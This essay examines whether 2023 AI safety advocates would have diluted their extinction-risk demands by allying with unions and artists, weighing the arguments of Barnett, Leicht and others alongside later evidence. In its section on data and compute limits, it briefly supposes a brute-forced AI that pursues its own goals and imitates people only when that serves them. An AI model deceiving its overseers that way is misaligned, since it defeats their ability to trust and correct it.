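# Would alliances with labor and artists have diluted the demands of AI safety advocates?

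## The alliance that was possible in 2023 and what dilution means

In 2023 three groups pressed for limits on artificial intelligence. Safety advocates, who campaign on AI mainly because they fear catastrophe or human extinction, wanted to slow or supervise frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Trade unions wanted to stop employers from using AI to replace or dismiss workers. Artists and writers wanted control over the use of their work as training data for AI models. The groups mostly campaigned separately. Safety advocates have argued since late 2022 over whether to join forces with the other two, and much of the argument is about the worry that the demands aimed at preventing catastrophe would get lost in a joint campaign.

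### What each group asked for

Safety advocates made their best-known demand in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter the Future of Life Institute published on March 22, 2023. Its signers asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. They also wanted outside audits, new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters and liability for harm. They did not want all AI work to stop, and hoped labs would use the pause to make existing systems safer. Safety advocates often call this approach differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones.

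In May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and others, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). In October, the youth group Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the pause letter, asked Congress for a licensing system in *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023). Developers would have to show that an advanced model was safe before deploying it, and independent evaluations would cover discrimination as well as loss of control. Pauses, licenses and compulsory tests are all catastrophic-risk demands, meaning measures to prevent mass death or the loss of human control. Some advocates later added a call for a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly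 all mental work.

Unions asked for a say over AI at work and for limits on replacing workers with it. Their most visible fight was in Hollywood, where film and television writers struck from May to September 2023 and actors from July to November. Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over, and Yes, Studios Can Use AI* reports that the writers first proposed that studios not use AI to write or rewrite their material, and that the studios offered annual meetings about technology instead. The final contract still allowed studios to use AI, according to the Writers Guild of America (WGA) summary for members, but it said AI output could not count as literary or source material, so studios could not use it to undercut a writer's credit. It also barred companies from forcing writers to use AI and required them to disclose any AI-generated material they gave to writers. Terms like these are job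 protection, meaning rules that limit the replacement of workers by AI. They are also deployment limits, because they restrict how a studio uses a finished system but not which systems OpenAI can train.

Artists asked for consent, credit and compensation. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who had worked on Marvel films, presented these demands to a Senate subcommittee in July. The *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (2023) calls for companies to train only on work whose makers have opted in, and to open their training data to inspection. Ortiz was also suing Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, companies behind image generators, over the use of her art. The Authors Guild made the same complaint about books in its testimony for the hearing.

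Safety advocates and artists shared some language. The pause letter asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones," and Ortiz warned senators that nurses, teachers and accountants might be next after illustrators. But the shared words hid a disagreement about what AI could do. Ortiz called generative AI an "existential threat to our careers" and, in the same testimony, described it as human intelligence in new packaging, unable to create anything that wasn't in its training data. Someone who believes that has little reason to worry about superintelligence. In a conflationary alliance, people rally to the same word or slogan but understand it differently, and "existential" could easily have been such a word in 2023.

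### Whether both sides were willing

Neither side was especially eager for an alliance in 2023. Safety advocates first quarreled openly with AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as biased algorithms and were closer to the unions in outlook. Margaret Mitchell, whose work the pause letter cited, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have." Mitchell and three co-authors agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained in a statement that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

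AI ethics researchers had their own worry about dilution. They believed that money and attention for extinction risk came at the expense of people whom AI was already harming. Safety researchers disputed that there was such an imbalance and thought the ethicists were busy with minor problems while a catastrophe approached. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) records these grievances but warns that the two camps are partly stereotypes. Yet both camps supported many of the same policies. The ethicists' grievance had a basis in at least one case. In Canada, letters from artists and from civil liberties groups drew less notice than the pause letter, according to The Conversation's *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future*.

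Union leaders were unenthusiastic too. On October 30, 2023, two days before the British government's AI Safety Summit, the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, helped to organize an open letter from more than 100 organizations and individuals, including the AFL-CIO, its American counterpart. They objected that the summit dwelt on "remote 'existential risks'" and left out the workers and communities that AI affected most. They may have been partly angry at being excluded, since their main request was to take part as equals, and they acknowledged that dealing with present harms would help to manage future ones. But the objections continued after the summit. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) describes a March 2024 letter, joined by the AFL-CIO's technology institute, that told the government's new AI Safety Institute to begin with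 present harms.

Even licensing, which sounds like the easiest demand to share, had critics among the likely allies. The Verge's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly* quotes Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, as saying that licensing could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that spared companies real liability.

A few people on the safety side did reach out. Gideon Futerman argued for common cause against corporate power in *We are fighting a shared battle*, a week before the pause letter. Later that year the safety researchers Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, urged readers of *TIME* to discuss present harms and doomsday together. The October licensing letter was a small joint campaign, but its partners were a youth movement and a think tank, with no union or artists' guild. A merger of the movements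 was therefore never available. Safety advocates could plausibly have had joint letters in 2023, and perhaps a joint bill, with whichever unions and artists' groups would accept talk of extinction.

### Three forms of dilution

Safety advocates have long feared that other concerns would push extinction risk out of legislation entirely, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounted in 2026. Dilution means that an alliance weakens demands about catastrophic risk, which can happen in three ways. The examples below are invented.

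The first is loss of attention. Suppose a safety group brings 200 people to a rally, and every sign is about extinction. A year later it marches with unions and illustrators, and 10,000 people come, but only 500 of the signs mention extinction. A senator's aide who reads the coverage learns that voters worry mostly about jobs, deepfakes and electricity bills, and less about extinction. To detect this loss, researchers could measure how much of the speeches, press coverage and meetings with legislators dealt with catastrophe before and after the alliance, and test in surveys whether people who hear about job losses worry less about extinction. They would need to track both shares and totals, because in the example the share of signs about extinction fell from all of them to one in twenty while their number more than doubled. The smaller share matters if legislators act only on the top item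 of a list. If they respond to the number of people who care, the alliance has helped.

Dilution can also mean that a coalition's demands change. Suppose a coalition drafts a bill that requires developers to test whether frontier models can help with biological weapons and to disclose their training data. The testing clause is losing the bill votes, and the artists' groups have more members, so the coalition drops the clause and a bill on training data alone passes. Researchers could look for this kind of dilution by comparing successive drafts of bills and platforms, with some record of who asked for each cut. That record is essential because industry lobbyists can kill a testing clause without help from any ally. A weaker text counts as dilution only if the allies removed the clause or traded it away. The extreme case is capture, in which members whose aims differ from the founders' take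 over the whole agenda.

Loss of freedom to bargain is harder to see. For example, congressional leaders might offer compulsory testing of frontier models in exchange for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Safety advocates would want to take the deal. Their allies would refuse because they would lose state rules on firing by algorithm and on digital copies of actors, and the safety advocates, having promised to stand with them, would refuse too. The advocates' platform would be unchanged, and they may still open every speech with extinction. Showing that this had happened would require evidence that an offer was made, that safety advocates wanted to accept it, and that they refused because an ally objected. Negotiators seldom publish such evidence. The allies' veto can also help the advocates if the other side improves its offer to win the allies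 over.

None of the three shows by itself that an alliance was a mistake. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that safety advocates alone have a one in twenty chance of passing a strong testing law, and with allies they have a one in five chance of passing a law half as good. The alliance has cut the demand in half and doubled the expected result (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, against 0.05). People who agree about how much an alliance would dilute their demands can still disagree about whether to join it, because they disagree about the advocates' chance of passing the strong law alone.

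### Why later evidence only partly answers the question

Nobody built the large alliance in 2023, so the question is counterfactual. The available evidence is the groups' record of campaigning separately and the alliances that people tried from 2024 to 2026.

Without labor and artists, safety advocates had mixed results. The labs did not pause, but advocates working quietly with officials did get a transparency regime in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and a British institute to test models. President Trump later rescinded the order, which Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites as a sign of how fragile such wins were. The later alliances are flawed evidence because partners who expected to quarrel presumably never formed one, so those on record probably look more harmonious than a hurried coalition in 2023 would have been.

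Conditions had also changed by then, most visibly in the level of public attention. The pause letter has 31,810 signatures, while a September 2025 statement from the same institute, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, has 134,015. Signature counts are a crude measure, and the texts differ, but the growth in local protest is harder to dismiss. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) counts over 800 community groups in 49 American states organizing against data centers, more than double the number at the start of that year. An ally in 2026 could bring crowds that hardly existed in 2023, but also concerns about water use and power bills that could compete with extinction for prominence in a joint campaign.

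Party positions also changed. By the time of the licensing letter in October 2023, a Democratic senator, Richard Blumenthal, and a Republican one, Josh Hawley, had proposed a similar plan. Partisan coding, in which an issue comes to be seen as belonging to one political party, had not gone far. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI, but by March 2026 he was accepting some rules on contentious issues such as child safety and electricity prices, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes. A union alliance in 2026 faces politicians who have already taken sides, at least in part. In 2023 an alliance might have influenced which sides they took, and later experience is a poor guide to whether it would have.

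The technology has also changed since 2023. In March of that year Reuters described GPT-4 as able to hold a human-like conversation, compose songs and summarize long documents. In 2026 the political analyst Anton Leicht discussed, in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, what would follow if AI agents began to replace junior white-collar workers. A union official had more excuse for calling extinction remote in 2023 than now. So if allies dropped a catastrophic-risk demand even in 2026, they would very likely have dropped it in 2023 too, but if they accepted one in 2026, they might well have refused it three years earlier.

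### The main positions

Barnett (2022), in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, argued against an alliance with artists because the rules artists wanted would restrict the wrong things. A neo-Luddite, an often hostile label, is someone who opposes a technology because of what it does to work and ways of life. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), objected to popular movements more broadly, because safety advocates would lose control of their message. Others think that safety advocates lacked the numbers to win alone, a view that Park and Tegmark (2023) formalized mathematically in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*. Still others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, favor a limited alliance. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they welcome anyone who wants to ban superintelligence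 and ask them not to bundle the ban with AI art or any other cause.

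## The case against: artists' rules would restrict the wrong things

Barnett posted his argument on December 26, 2022, on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Earlier that month, digital artists had held a mass protest against AI images on the portfolio site ArtStation, and a few people were reportedly organizing to hire a lobbyist to press for stricter copyright law. Some of Barnett's friends thought that safety advocates should side with the artists, whether or not they agreed with the cause, because doing so would slow AI down.

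Barnett argued mainly that the artists' rules were a poor way to delay AI. He was writing for people who wanted that delay, and he had some sympathy with them. He also felt sorry for artists who would lose income, but thought nearly free, personalized entertainment was too valuable to give up for their sake.

### Barnett's argument

AI developers need several things, chiefly computing power ("compute"), data and better algorithms, and a law that restricts one of them doesn't restrict the others. An image company that loses access to scraped illustrations can still buy more chips, and its engineers can still look for ways to train better models on fewer pictures. Barnett conceded that it might make sense to obstruct AI progress by any available means if progress were a single quantity that laws could only raise or lower.

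Barnett worried more about the kind of AI that would result. Developers short of chips will build different systems from developers short of data, and some systems are easier to align with the goals people intend. He wanted safety advocates to pick restrictions that favor the safer systems, which is differential technological development applied to lawmaking. Artists pick restrictions to protect their livelihoods, so any gain for safety would be a coincidence.

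Barnett's example was a copyright law that would let companies train commercial models only on very permissively licensed material, such as works in the public domain. Talking to such a model, he wrote, might feel like talking to someone from more than 95 years ago. More seriously, the law might keep labs from getting data they wanted for alignment research, which in 2022 they could generally get unless it was private. Nobody knew yet which data would matter, and Barnett saw that as a reason not to let a law written for another purpose limit what labs could use.

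A bad rule could also be hard to get rid of. Barnett did not explain how, but if Congress set up a system for licensing training data, the companies that sell licenses would probably defend it, and legislators who had just finished one AI law might not want to start on another. Advocates who later wanted compulsory testing would then find it harder to get than if Congress had done nothing.

Barnett also mentioned, but did not rely on, earlier writers' warning that blocking one input creates an overhang, a stock of unused potential that developers exploit all at once when the block ends. Suppose a law keeps labs from training on most of the web for five years while chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. When the law lapses, a lab might jump from a weak model to a very strong one, and researchers would never get to study the models in between. A temporary cap on compute would have the same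 effect, and the six-month pause that safety advocates demanded in 2023 would have it on a small scale. Overhang is a problem with temporary limits in general, so it hardly counts against artists' rules in particular.

Barnett's argument still left room for some cooperation. He had little objection to people telling the artists that they also wanted delay, but for a different reason. He objected to working for the artists' own policies in the hope that these were better than nothing, which he thought might also be mildly dishonest. David Manheim complained in a comment that the post condemned collaboration without saying which kinds were bad. Barnett admitted to some vagueness and said, as an example, that he would not fund the artists' lobbying group. He added that he was not asking anyone to refuse to associate with artists, and put the word "slightly" back in his title.

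The dilution Barnett feared was therefore a change that safety advocates would make to their own demands. They would spend their effort on a copyright campaign they would never have designed, even if nobody struck out their testing clause.

### Whether the rules would hurt alignment more than they slowed AI

Casper, a commenter on Barnett's post, thought it attacked a position nobody held, since allying with a group for one purpose does not mean adopting its agenda. Casper also replied that harm to alignment research proves little by itself, because a law that hinders alignment researchers may hinder everyone else more. Suppose, with invented figures, that dangerous AI is ten years away and a reliable way to align it is twelve years away. A data law that delays dangerous AI by four years and alignment by one puts alignment first, in year 13 against year 14. If the delays are reversed, dangerous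 AI arrives in year 11 and alignment in year 16, and the law has made things much worse. Casper asked for a concrete story in which a copyright law would have the second effect. The post contains only the general worry that some useful dataset might be off limits.

Another commenter, Quintin Pope, came closer to giving one. Pope thought the best hopes for alignment all begin with a model imitating people. Language models get their human values mainly from human writing, so a model that learns from fewer people may imitate them less reliably and miss the subtler values. Pope also thought broad limits on data could be unfair, because people whose work was left out would have no influence on the values of the first transformative systems. This is a good argument against a public-domain-only law. But models also get many of their abilities from that writing, so the law would hold back capabilities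 too, and Pope did not say whether alignment or capabilities would suffer more.

Lauro Langosco argued that strong data restrictions would hurt capabilities more than alignment, because their plain effect is to slow AI down, while their effects on alignment are speculative and probably weaker. Langosco thought it might be bad if companies could no longer collect data from ChatGPT's users for fine-tuning, the extra training that adjusts a model's behavior, but that artists were unlikely to win such a rule. Sevilla, another commenter, guessed that the data most useful for alignment, such as scores and direct feedback, was not public, so stricter copyright would not affect it.

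Barnett's example was also harsher than what the artists wanted. A commenter called c.trout, who sympathized with them, had not heard any visual artist call for an outright ban on copyrighted training data. They wanted companies to ask first, or pay, or both, which was roughly how the music industry was already treated. Dance Diffusion, a music generator, was built under tighter data restrictions than the image generator Stable Diffusion, and c.trout asked whether it was any less aligned as a result. Anyone would struggle to measure that, so it is doubtful that pictures and songs matter much to alignment.

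That defense works better for some versions of the artists' demand than others. Most text would remain available if Congress applied Ortiz's opt-in rule only to illustrations. But companies could not realistically ask permission from everyone who has ever posted on a forum, so a rule that covered all of them might come fairly close to the law Barnett described.

Sevilla therefore wanted to judge the likely laws one at a time. Labels on AI-generated content seemed slightly good for safety, and safety advocates had asked for them before. Sevilla was undecided about denying copyright to AI-generated images and about pressing social media companies to show such images to fewer people. Both would make image generation less profitable, but both held AI content to a standard that human work did not have to meet. An opt-in rule for training data would be a nuisance for developers. It might also create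 a market in carefully assembled datasets, which hardly existed in 2022 because copyright was so hard to enforce. If so, the rule could improve the data that labs train on, which would work against efforts to delay AI development.

Casper was more optimistic about restrictive copyright law as a way to slow AI development, because it would cut the revenue of companies that were also doing riskier work and could set legal precedents for other kinds of AI. Chris Leong feared that it would slow responsible projects in Western countries without affecting less responsible ones elsewhere. Both effects are plausible, and nobody in the discussion tried to estimate their size.

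Langosco and Barnett held similar views on alliances themselves. Langosco expected a successful alliance to identify the groups' shared interests and push only for those, and Barnett's post does not rule that out. They disagreed about whether allies would stop there. A commenter called Dzoldzaya doubted that they would, writing that safety advocates could not choose which regulations a government adopted and could at best win a say in negotiations where everyone else wanted something different. Dzoldzaya still favored an alliance, because a small, professional group might lead a larger and angrier one, and because people who have lost their livelihood to AI may find it easier to see AI as a menace to everyone.

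Refusing the alliance also had a drawback that Barnett did not account for. Artists pressed for opt-in rules in 2023 without help from safety advocates, so the rules were still a possibility, but nobody involved was asking for an exemption for alignment research. Such an exemption would have answered much of Barnett's objection, and artists might have agreed to it, since safety researchers do not compete with illustrators.

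### When a limit on data or compute helps

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought most limits on data and compute might well be good on balance, but that whether they made AI safer depended on the order of three thresholds. Each threshold is an amount of resources that a developer needs to build transformative AI (AI powerful enough to transform society).

Kosoy guessed that brute force would require the most data and compute, and an enormous amount of both. Kosoy believed that the algorithms of 2022 lacked some key ingredients of general intelligence, but that a large enough training run might discover them by itself, as evolution produced human intelligence without being intelligent itself. This would also be dangerous, because the resulting system could have its own goals and imitate people only when that served those goals. A developer who already had the missing algorithms and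 made no attempt at alignment would need far less data and compute. One who also wanted an aligned system would need somewhat more than that, because safeguards use up resources.

In this invented example, the careless design needs 10 units of resources, the aligned design needs 30, and brute force needs 100. Caps at four levels would have these effects.

| Legal cap | What developers can build | Result |
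|---|---|---|
| 150 units | Everything, including AI by brute force | Someone may build a dangerous system without understanding it |
| 50 units | Aligned or careless AI, once they have the missing algorithms | The best case, because brute force is out of reach |
| 20 units | Careless AI only | The worst case |
| 5 units | No transformative AI | The cap buys time |

The safety of the strictest cap depends on how the government lifts it. If it raises the cap slowly, developers pass through the range between 10 and 30 units, where they can build a careless system but not yet an aligned one. The danger in Kosoy's model therefore comes from lifting a restriction gradually, whereas Barnett's overhang came from lifting one suddenly.

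Even the 50-unit cap only makes an aligned system possible. It wouldn't stop a careless developer with the right algorithms, who needs just 10 units. And if Kosoy's guess about the order is wrong, so that brute force needs 30 units and the aligned design 100, every cap low enough to stop brute force would also stop the aligned design. The only benefit of a cap would then be delay.

Kosoy gave reasons on both sides and called the overall conclusion uncertain. A theory good enough to align an AI should also make it more efficient, and an AI able to transform society should be able to work out what people value without much more data. On the other hand, several of the alignment methods proposed at the time had substantial overheads, and a careful developer might have to avoid efficient techniques that nobody fully understands. Data and compute may also have different thresholds, so a country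 could set one limit well and the other badly.

Under this model, a public-domain-only law might cut data severely enough to push labs past one of these thresholds, for better or worse. A law on illustrations would remove only a small part of a language model's training data and would most likely not push any developer past a threshold. That makes it useless as a safety measure but also fairly harmless, and Barnett's case depends on the artists' rules being harmful or at least a serious waste of effort.

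### What happened to training data after 2022

American courts have not imposed anything like the law in Barnett's example. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026), two California judges found in June 2025 that AI companies had made fair use of books, a defense to copyright claims, though one warned that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but the court distinguished the tool from generative AI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

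None of this has visibly slowed frontier training. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it has historically. Progress might have been faster still without the lawsuits, but Anthropic sped up despite paying a $1.5 billion settlement. Casper doubted that lawmakers would ever overhaul copyright so drastically, and so far they have not, so nobody has tested Barnett's claim that strict data rules would damage alignment.

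Barnett's later work is relevant to the other half of his argument, that developers would get around a restriction on scraped data. He launched a startup, Mechanize, with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil to develop virtual work environments (founding announcement, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *You Better Mechanize*). Mechanize puts coding agents into simulated software projects, where they add features and debug unfamiliar code, and a program grades the results for use in training and testing, according to ifeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). The company says its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work.

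*Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. By September, Besiroglu and more than ten engineers had moved to Google DeepMind, and Mechanize had lost its founding team, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (Sina, 2026). Google evidently thought purpose-built training environments were worth a great deal, and no rule about scraped illustrations would affect them. This supports the claim that artists' rules would restrict the wrong input, but it weakens the claim that they would deprive alignment research of data, because researchers who can have training data made to order depend less on what they can copy from the web. In 2022 and 2023, when labs relied more on public text, a broad data law would probably have had more effect on both AI development and alignment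 research.

Barnett's later views and work also raise the question of how much weight safety advocates should give his advice. In 2022 he wrote with sympathy for delay. He has since argued that accelerating AI would be good, and he went on to found Mechanize, which aims to automate the work that unions want to protect. thezvi, a critic, thinks the founders' decision to start the company follows from their beliefs, including that human-level AI is relatively far off and that the problems it brings will be easy to solve. In a later comment on an effective altruism forum, Barnett put the chance that all intelligent life dies out this century at around 1 percent. That is not an estimate of human extinction, since an AI that outlived humanity could count as intelligent life.

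None of this weakens the argument about inputs. Readers can check it without knowing who wrote it, and Barnett had said openly in 2022 that he valued AI art. His later views matter more for the parts of the post that depend on personal judgment, especially his guess about how much time was left.

### The five-year exception

Barnett made one exception to his advice. If very powerful AI was less than five years away, safety advocates might have little choice but to join vaguely friendly groups and help them pass poorly designed regulations, which he called "desperate, but sensible." He was somewhat more optimistic about how much time was left, and expected advocates to get other chances to push for regulation openly on the grounds of extinction, which he thought people would naturally care about. He was partly right. The pause letter appeared three months after his post, and the one-sentence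 statement on extinction two months after that. Both drew attention, but the labs did not pause.

The five years after the post end in December 2027. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an update to their forecasts. All of them think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have its AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. So if "very powerful" means able to take over AI research, their forecasts imply that Barnett's exception probably applied when he wrote it. If it means better than top experts at virtually all tasks, the odds that it applied are about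 even.

Their forecast changed a lot in a short time, which is a reason for some caution. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because of METR's estimate about Anthropic, from which the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The chance of an acceleration that large by November was no more than 4 percent in any of the group's models. METR would not be surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and a speedup of 1.3 times would be a much less dramatic finding.

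Erdil, Barnett's co-founder and now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that self-reinforcing AI research will produce an explosive advance within three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, more than seventeen years after Barnett's post. Patel, who has invested in Mechanize, falls between them and expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026).

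These forecasts date from 2026, but safety advocates in 2023 had to act on what they could know then. Those who already expected dangerous AI by 2027 could have cited Barnett's own exception to support an alliance with artists, but those who expected it in 2040 could not. Applying the same test today gives a clearer answer, because Patel's date and the AI Futures Project's both fall within the next five years, and even Erdil sees a real chance of an explosive advance in that time.

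Still, the exception assumes that a poorly designed rule would arrive in time to slow AI development, and that weakness would have mattered in 2023 as well. The appeals court ruled in the ROSS case three years and nine months after Barnett's post, and it left the question of generative AI undecided. A copyright bill would have had to pass Congress and then survive the companies' lawsuits before it stopped any training run. If dangerous AI was five years away, a data law might have taken effect at about the time the law ceased to matter. If dangerous AI was twenty years away, Barnett's advice to wait for a better law applies.

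Barnett also made the exception for people with hardly any other option, but by March 2023 safety advocates had a demand of their own that would have worked much faster, a pause on the largest training runs. A pause takes effect on the day the labs or a government agree to it, and it restricts frontier AI development directly, whatever data the labs use. Lifland and colleagues now ask for much the same policy, with an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. Someone who expected AI within five years therefore had good reason in 2023 to want the artists as allies who would sign a call for a pause, rather than as allies in passing a copyright bill.

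## The case against: a broad movement would lose control of its message

Barnett would have had little reason to object to artists who signed a call for a pause. But the alliance would have had to keep calling for a pause even when most of its supporters were artists and workers. Leicht argued in September 2025 that a popular movement could not be relied on to do so. At the time, Yudkowsky and Soares were about to publish their book, and PauseAI, a group that protests for a halt to frontier AI development, was gaining supporters. Leicht believed that the push for a mass movement was well funded, and he expected it to do more harm than good.

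### Leicht's argument

Leicht reasons that few people will march over complicated arguments about losing control of AI, even after years of magazine covers on the subject. Organizers would therefore have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology in general. These recruits would hold on to the simple demands that brought them in, while the policies that would reduce the risk kept changing. Because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, the movement would not notice that it had stopped helping, and causes that are easier to explain would take it over. Politicians would suspect that someone had manufactured the public's worries about AI, and safety experts would get the blame for whatever the protesters did.

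These arguments are about a movement that safety advocates build themselves. The AFL-CIO and the Writers Guild had members, elected leaders and dues long before AI became an issue, and Leicht would welcome narrow groups that speak for workers or artists. Only some of his claims apply to an alliance with such organizations.

His starting point has good support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization, while messages about nearer harms such as lost jobs raise public concern. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, whose 2025 poll found existential risk last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer. Turnout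 at a march against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 is consistent with these findings, at a couple of hundred people at most.

A safety group has to widen its message to attract a large following on its own. In principle, it can avoid this by allying with unions, which bring their own supporters and can speak to them about jobs.

### Demands that go out of date

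Leicht thinks nobody yet knows which policies will work. That depends on factors such as how competitive Chinese models are and whether models gain their abilities in the main training run or in later stages. Many proposed laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations, such as 10^25. If developers learn to improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each use, a model below the threshold can be as dangerous as one above it. Leicht says a movement built around that threshold, or around a pause at the level of GPT-4, would have an unworkable demand today.

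Experts can drop such a demand quickly, but a movement's members, in his view, tend to treat a change of goal as a betrayal and may split over it. His example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. The campaign united people with many different grievances behind one demand, but could not easily move them to another afterwards. UKIP, the party most identified with leaving, did poorly in the following years.

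One reader drew the opposite lesson from Brexit. Less than a decade after the vote, much the same coalition had reassembled under the same leader, who now said that elites had thwarted Brexit. A movement to pause AI might likewise keep expanding its goals and blame each failure on AI elites, which the reader said seldom leads to good policy. So Leicht may be wrong that movements can't change their demands but right that they won't change them in the direction experts want.

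The Leave campaign also won. A fixed demand is a handicap only if it is the wrong one. PauseAI chose a single demand because it thinks a movement can't rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies. It asks for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI under an international treaty. That wording has held up better than the 2023 letter's because it doesn't name a model that the labs would soon surpass.

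Unions are used to changing what they ask for. The Writers Guild first proposed a ban on AI scriptwriting, settled for much less in 2023, and didn't fall apart. The difficulty in an alliance is getting everyone to agree to a change. If safety advocates had persuaded three unions in 2023 to back a limit of 10^25 operations, they would later have had to explain to each why the number no longer worked, and union leaders who had just persuaded their members to support it might have refused to change it. This part of Leicht's argument is probably stronger for 2023 than for 2025, since both of his examples of outdated demands come from the earlier period.

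### How another cause could take over

Leicht points out that AI safety advocates have no number that measures their progress. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so if seat belt laws stop bringing the number down, they can turn to car design or speed limits, and their supporters will understand why. In AI safety, some apparent victories may even be setbacks, such as labs keeping their most advanced models for internal use instead of releasing them.

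In an alliance between AI safety groups and unions, only the unions could have shown results. The Writers Guild could show its members a contract, but a safety group that had helped make extinction slightly less likely would have had no way to show it. The coalition's staff, who need successes to report, would have had good reason to spend their time on contracts. Think tanks can also drift from their goals, since they can't see the risk of extinction fall either, but they would not have had this added reason to work on contracts.

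Legislators could exploit the same imbalance. Leicht expects them to look for the easiest way to reward a movement's voters, and if those voters just want "AI regulation", almost any AI law will satisfy them. Unions would be harder to satisfy with an empty law because they know what they want. But a senator could give them a rule against firing by algorithm, leave out compulsory testing, and please nearly everyone in the coalition.

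This process ends in capture. Leicht thinks a safety movement could turn into "an everything bagel of populist commitments" as campaigns against corporations, bias or environmental damage crowd in, especially in the run-up to the 2028 presidential election. He gives no example from AI safety, and the movement he was writing about barely existed. A small example comes from PauseAI's protest outside OpenAI's offices in March 2024, where one participant remembers the most talented speaker condemning AI companies for violence against Palestinians. A single speech isn't capture, but it shows that a safety group can lose control of what is said at its own protest even without a formal ally.

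Union members could have taken over a joint platform with a safety group, because a federation with millions of members would expect more say over it than a group that can bring 200 people to a march. They could not have taken over the safety group itself, because they would have stayed in their unions and had no vote on its board.

Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who has worked on AI safety since 2021, told Transformer that in an alliance with broader anti-AI groups, safety advocates would be overwhelmed by passionate people with "a really bad and possibly counterproductive understanding of the situation." Nguyen's example was the quarrel over how much water data centers use. That example fits local campaigns against data centers better than it fits unions, which have their own researchers and lawyers. But an artist like Ortiz, who told the Senate that generative AI can't create anything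 outside its training data, would also have misunderstood the situation by Nguyen's standards.

Cathy Rogers, a research consultant who co-wrote a report on AI activism for Social Change Lab, thinks many technical and policy people underestimate what the public can grasp. She told Transformer that some are "very rude and dismissive" about public involvement. Her view answers Nguyen's doubts about the public's competence, but well-informed groups can still want different things. Rogers attributed the climate movement's success to agreement on one overall goal, to slow and reverse warming, and was unsure whether the groups worried about AI could ever agree on theirs. She thought they might if they met regularly.

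Safety advocates argued over the same point in 2026, when PauseAI's British branch marched with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with present harms. The march drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Pull the Plug wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. One forum commenter thought this would probably be a disaster, because much of the public has been so wrong about vaccines and nuclear power. Another replied that assemblies pay a few people to study an issue in depth with experts, and that this works fairly well. If so, the public is ignorant partly because people lack the time to learn.

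Transformer asked Leicht the question again in 2026. He described a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, said he had no solution, and was wary of discussing extinction with people who lacked the background to contribute. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, called this attitude a kind of "anti-politics." McCoy argued that Congress will pass laws on AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that show up will decide what is in them.

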